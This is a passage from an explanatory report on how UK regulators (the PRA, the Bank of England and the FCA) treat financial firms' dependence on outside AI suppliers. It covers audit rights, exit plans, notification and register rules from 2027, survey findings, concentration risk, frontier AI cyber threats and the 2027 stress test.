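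For material outsourcing, the contract should give the firm, its auditors, the PRA and the Bank full access and unrestricted audit rights. The PRA says firms must use these rights when appropriate, not just negotiate them. Firms can send auditors to the supplier, share an audit with other customers or rely on certificates and independent reports. If a visit would endanger the supplier's other customers, the parties may agree on another form of assurance, but the firm should inform its supervisor and keep its right to visit.

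Certificates have particular limits for AI. The PRA expects them to be up to date, to cover the systems the firm has identified as important and to test whether the controls work. A certificate for a data centre's security may meet these expectations without covering whether the model misjudges loan applicants. A report on the model itself may be out of date after the next update. Shared audits have a similar weakness, because two banks may use the same model for different purposes. The PRA expects each firm to work out what a shared audit's findings mean for its own business.

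### Suppliers behind the supplier

A firm should agree to material sub-outsourcing only if it creates no undue operational risk. The sub-outsourced provider should also undertake to give the firm, the Bank and the PRA audit rights equivalent to those they have over the main supplier. The contract should require the supplier to report planned changes early enough for the firm to assess them and object.

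In PS7/21, the PRA says a firm must make sure that its supplier properly manages the supplier's own suppliers. It does not expect the firm to monitor them directly. This is more practical for the insurer with the claims software, which has no contract with the model company, but it assumes that the software vendor has some influence over that company. A small vendor may be unable to obtain audit rights for its customers from a large AI company. It may also switch between several companies' models to save money, which would make it difficult to give advance notice of each change. If an insurer does have its own contract with the model company, the PRA suggests using that relationship to assess the company's resilience.

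The PRA expects firms to review and manage their overall reliance on third parties, including the concentration that arises when apparently unconnected suppliers depend on the same sub-contractor. A bank might buy fraud screening, customer service and document checking from three vendors and discover that all three use the same company's model. Replacing one vendor would then do little to reduce the risk. The government has put four large technology companies under direct oversight as critical third parties, but firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

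### Continuity plans and stressed exit

A firm needs a business continuity plan and a documented exit plan for each material outsourcing arrangement. The continuity plan should cover the service stopping or deteriorating to an unacceptable level, including because a model gradually gets worse. The exit plan should cover a planned departure and a stressed exit, which is a last resort for a disruption the firm can't manage in other ways, such as the supplier's insolvency. Firms should start work on both plans before they sign the contract.

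The Prudential Regulation Authority does not prescribe how a firm should exit an outsourcing arrangement. The firm might bring the work in-house, move to another supplier or use a temporary measure such as escrow, in which an independent party holds the technology and releases it if the supplier fails. Escrow would be difficult for a large hosted model because the firm would also need suitable computers and staff to run it. An open-weight model that the firm has already tested may be a more realistic fallback, even if it is less capable.

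A substitute model that works may still make different decisions. Suppose a bank tests its current lending model and a possible replacement on 10,000 past applications. Each approves 6,000, but only 5,200 of those are the same, so each approves 800 that the other rejects. Switching would leave the approval rate at 60% but change the decision on 1,600 applications, or 16%.

The PRA expects firms to define a successful exit by measurable criteria such as cost, time, functionality and their impact tolerances. The bank could therefore decide in advance how many changed decisions it would accept and who would review them. It could run the comparison while the current supplier was still operating, which would be much easier than after an insolvency. This would also fit the PRA's expectation that firms test stressed exit plans as soon as practically possible.

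### Notices and the register from March 2027

From 18 March 2027, a firm must notify the PRA before it enters into or significantly changes a material third-party arrangement, whether or not the arrangement is outsourcing. The PRA had proposed to limit this requirement to arrangements that needed a high degree of due diligence, risk management or governance. The Bank of England's PS7/26 explains that the PRA extended the requirement to all material arrangements to match the FCA's approach. The firm sends one form through the FCA's online system. The PRA has set no minimum period of notice. It is not approving the arrangement and is unlikely to reply unless it wants more information or further action.

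The duty covers new and changed arrangements, so a bank need not notify the PRA of existing AI contracts that it leaves unchanged. It is less clear when a new model is a "significant" change. The PRA's examples include a material change in the scope of the service, a new way of handling sensitive data and a change in the supplier's ownership, but not the replacement of a model. A minor update would probably not qualify, but a new model that made lending decisions on a different basis probably would. If the supplier made that change at short notice, the bank might be unable to tell the PRA beforehand.

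Small credit unions do not have to send notices. Neither do firms whose supplier is in the same group and uses no outside provider for the service, although ring-fenced banks face stricter conditions. SS2/21 and PS7/26 also exempt the UK branches of overseas firms. But the new rule on notices does not list branches as an exception, while the rule on the register does, so a branch may want to check with its supervisor.

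Firms must also keep a register of their material third-party arrangements and submit it every year, within 90 days of the FCA opening the submission window. The register lists each arrangement's supplier and service, whether it supports an important business service, and the firm's risk assessments and recent audits. Firms must also rank the most critical companies in the supply chain, meaning those the supplier could not deliver the service without. Three respondents opposed the ranking, but the PRA kept it because it wants to find companies that many services depend on.

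The supplier ranking could be the most useful part of the register for tracing AI, though the PRA's feedback on supplier reporting in PS7/26 does not mention AI. If an insurer's claims software could not work without another company's model, that company should appear in the ranking even if the insurer has no contract with it. One respondent warned that suppliers might not provide the necessary information. The PRA replied that firms must take reasonable steps to obtain it.

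## What the PRA and the Bank have said about AI since 2025

The PRA will not receive its first registers of material suppliers until after March 2027. For now, the main public evidence on how far financial firms depend on AI from outside suppliers is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA and published on 26 October.

### How much firms depend on AI suppliers

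DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey to which 196 firms responded, 105 of them completing the full questionnaire. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that respondents reported and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, up from 33% and 35% in 2024. Third parties' share of highly material systems was therefore close to their share of all systems in 2024, but is now much larger. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) is consistent with the 35% figure. Firms rated 16% of third-party uses as highly material, the same proportion as for all uses, so third parties accounted for about a third of the highly material ones.

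The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The 2024 survey had 118 respondents and counted "use cases", while DIGIT's account of the 2026 survey refers to systems. A bank that uses one AI assistant for five tasks could report five use cases or one system. The regulators also caution that comparisons are limited because the respondents and scope changed.

The 53% also does not measure the share of AI contracts that firms will have to report to the PRA. Firms rated materiality themselves. In 2024 they used factors such as the number of customers affected and the model's importance to business decisions, but the PRA uses a different test for material third-party arrangements. The respondents also include firms that the PRA does not supervise.

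About their third-party AI, 24% of firms reported a deep understanding, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about security, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. In 2024, 34% of firms claimed "complete understanding", but that question also covered AI they had built themselves, so the two figures do not show a decline. The reliance on suppliers is more worrying for resilience, because a bank still has to test its own fallbacks.

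The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026. In the 2024 survey, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of those that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. These percentages are shares of relationships or mentions, so they don't measure how much work each provider does.

The survey also covered AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions as well as answer questions. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, but mostly with little autonomy.

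| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Firms could report more than one kind. The last row represents about two firms. The 2024 survey also put full autonomy at 2%, but as a share of use cases, so the matching figures don't show that nothing had changed. At most 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as making trades or starting payments.

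A firm can still depend heavily on an AI system that has little autonomy. In the earlier example, the insurer's claims model only reads evidence for a human, but claims stop without it. DIGIT also reports that 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. A firm without monitoring could easily miss a model that was still running but giving wrong answers.

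### What firms asked for and what the Bank promised

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on what was slowing AI adoption: one for challenger banks and larger UK-focused banks, one for global systemically important banks, and one for insurers. Its February 2026 summary reports support for the PRA's approach in all three. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI rules.

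Participants' complaints about suppliers resembled those in the responses to DP5/22. They said some AI companies knew little about the requirements on regulated firms, which slowed contract negotiations. Some participants thought the market would eventually produce minimum standards, though with drawbacks until then. Several suggested that the Bank could bring financial and technology companies together to agree minimum standards for AI suppliers. Some also warned that switching suppliers could become harder as firms built models into agents throughout their core processes, which would make a stressed exit harder.

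The proposal for minimum standards came from participants, and the Bank did not endorse it. The Bank's only additions to the summary are two footnotes, one citing slides on how firms were applying SS1/23 to AI and the other citing the data protection regulator's guidance on impact assessments.

On 1 April 2026 the Bank sent two letters about AI. In the first, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, and Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, replied to three ministers who had asked for a plan to enable safe AI innovation (Breeden and Woods, 2026). They said the PRA would build on SS1/23 during 2026, discuss AI with firms as a supervisory priority, repeat the roundtables and report on its progress every year. They were also keeping the technology-neutral approach under review, including whether "further action or guardrails might be needed".

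The letter tells ministers that most roundtable participants did not want detailed AI rules yet, but leaves out the suggestion of minimum standards for suppliers. Neither this letter nor the Bank's other letter of that day mentions SS1/21 or SS2/21. The PRA's plans for AI guidance in April were therefore mainly about model risk, although many of the firms' complaints had been about suppliers.

The Bank and the FCA set up the AI Consortium in May 2025 to gather views from industry and other experts. Its members are studying concentration among model providers, the use of AI in areas such as credit assessment and trading, the difficulty of explaining generative AI, and how AI could spread market shocks. The Consortium was due to publish a report in 2026.

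The AI Taskforce's work is more practical. The Taskforce belongs to the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank co-chairs with the trade body UK Finance. It has published a review of existing guidance, a model for dividing security responsibilities between AI suppliers and financial firms, and two severe but plausible scenarios involving attackers who use AI. The security model partly provides the standards that roundtable participants wanted. The scenarios give firms a starting point, since the PRA has declined to publish its own list. But these are industry documents, and firms that use them would still have to decide whether they suit their own services.

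### "Wait and see"

The second letter answered the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which had described the Bank's approach to AI in finance as "wait and see". The Committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026 and asked why the Treasury had been so slow to use its powers.

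Breeden (2026) rejected the description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The letter lists DP5/22, SS1/23, the surveys, the roundtables, the Consortium, the Taskforce and work with foreign regulators. Breeden wrote that the Bank was already analysing scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and markets, and studying whether AI trading agents might all buy or sell at once. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) led with this work when MPs published the letter in mid-April. Breeden was more tentative about operational resilience, saying the Bank was "working to incorporate" AI scenarios into its tests.

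The Bank had done a lot, but most of the work listed was to gather evidence or encourage discussion. Only SS1/23 set new expectations for how firms manage models, and it dates from 2023 and does not cover insurers or many smaller banks. The Committee's complaint about designations was also accurate, since the Treasury had not yet made any, though that decision was the Treasury's and not the Bank's.

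Breeden's better argument is that a rule written too early might have targeted the wrong uses of AI, because the Financial Policy Committee had found that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system. But in the same assessment, the Committee expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and new rules take a long time. The PRA took almost four years to go from its first discussion paper on resilience to rules in force, and firms then had another three years to comply fully. If the Bank waits for clear evidence of systemic risk, it may have to rely on the existing rules for several years after the evidence arrives.

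The Bank has since moved somewhat closer to the Committee's position on stress testing. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering a test of AI's wider effects. This test would be separate from the operational test planned for 2027.

### When many firms depend on the same supplier

The PRA's rules on resilience and suppliers apply to one firm at a time, which leaves a gap when many firms share a supplier. Suppose ten banks each screen 100,000 payments an hour with the same hosted model. All ten have the same second supplier as a fallback, and it has spare capacity for 300,000 payments an hour. Each bank tests its fallback separately and passes. If the first supplier fails, the banks will together need to screen a million payments an hour, 700,000 more than the second supplier can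 handle.

Each bank could have followed the rules carefully. A bank can ask its second supplier to reserve capacity, but it can't see other banks' contracts or make them choose a different supplier. A bank that pays for a less common fallback bears the whole cost, while its competitors get some of the benefit. A faulty update to a shared model would create a similar problem, because many banks could start misjudging payments on the same morning.

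The critical third parties regime is meant to deal with this by putting the supplier itself under oversight. The Treasury decides which companies to designate, and the Bank, the PRA and the FCA oversee the services those companies provide to the financial sector. The regulators published the final rules in November 2024. Breeden told the Committee that an AI supplier could be designated if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. In the example, regulators could ask a designated second supplier how much emergency capacity it had promised across all its customers. From 2027, the PRA's supplier register should also make such companies easier to spot.

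In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) told the Committee's chair on 9 July that the Treasury's first designations were expected within days. The government has since designated the four large technology companies mentioned earlier. Neither Breeden nor Bailey names an AI model developer as a candidate, and a bank's model supplier may not be covered. If a designated cloud company hosts another developer's model, oversight of the hosting might prevent a data-centre outage but would not necessarily stop the developer from releasing a faulty update.

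Designation may make a failure less likely or shorter, but the banks would still depend on the same company. Bailey also said that some important technology suppliers may fall below the threshold for designation.

### AI as a cause of disruption

During 2026 the authorities shifted their attention towards AI as a threat to firms' systems, including at firms that use little AI themselves. Their main concern was frontier AI, the most capable models available. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) dates their first joint statement on the subject to 15 May.

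In the statement, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury say that frontier models' cyber capabilities already exceed those of a skilled practitioner, and that the models work faster and at lower cost. They say firms should make sure their boards understand the risk, fix more software flaws and fix them faster, keep track of outside software, including open source, and be able to recover quickly. According to a footnote, the statement is not meant to introduce new expectations.

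The statement fits the existing resilience rules closely. A bank cannot fix a flaw in open source software if it doesn't know which of its services use the software, and mapping should identify them. Impact tolerances are meant to ensure fast recovery. But firms may still need to change what they do despite the footnote, because the existing rules depend on what counts as a severe but plausible disruption. In July, Bailey wrote that frontier AI "raises the bar" for such scenarios, since it is likely to make attacks faster, larger and more complex. A bank's recovery plan that was adequate in 2024 could therefore be inadequate in 2026, even if the rules and the bank's systems have not changed.

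Bailey also described a way for AI to cause disruption without an attacker. If models find many more flaws, firms and their suppliers will have to install many more fixes, and any fix can go wrong. If one fix in a hundred causes an outage, a bank that installs 50 a month can expect an outage every two months. If it installs 500 a month, it can expect five outages a month. The bank would need to test fixes more efficiently as well as install them faster.

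Bailey noted that success in test environments did not prove that models could reliably attack well-defended firms, and that developers were restricting access to the most powerful models. He did not expect these limits to last. By late November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was pointing to further progress in AI agents and open-weight models, which makes restricted access less reassuring. The report also says that shared technologies and providers are deepening connections across the financial system.

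The authorities published a further set of cyber practices in November. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes them as non-binding and separate from a consultation on cyber risk that was open at the same time. The authorities warn that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it. A firm would still be unwise to ignore this warning when it designs its tests. For example, a bank that usually takes two weeks to fix a serious flaw might test what would happen if attackers used it within two days.

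The consultation runs until 26 February 2027. According to Business Quarter, the proposed guidance explains how existing requirements on governance, resilience and third parties apply to cyber security, and adds no new rules. Stricter expectations may come later for some firms. Bailey said the Bank was considering whether the systems behind the most critical services needed better means of recovery, such as a way to rebuild them from scratch in an isolated environment or a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum service. A stand-in would be of limited use to a bank that depends on a hosted model if the stand-in needed the same model to approve payments.

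### The 2027 stress test

The Bank plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. Business Quarter, reporting on the November *Financial Stability Report*, says the test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 in which financial authorities would practise coordinating their response to several frontier AI incidents at once.

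The Bank of England describes the stress test as exploratory. It invites systemic firms to take part voluntarily, in rotation, and uses the results to look for weaknesses across the sector. This should allow the Bank to examine problems like the ten banks' shared fallback, which no bank could discover by testing alone. The stress test won't certify that any firm can stay within its impact tolerances, and each firm still has to run its own scenario tests under SS1/21, whether or not it takes part.

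The available description of the 2027 scenario emphasises cyberattacks, and it is not clear whether the test will also cover the failure of an AI supplier. The 2026 test of a cloud failure is closer to that problem.
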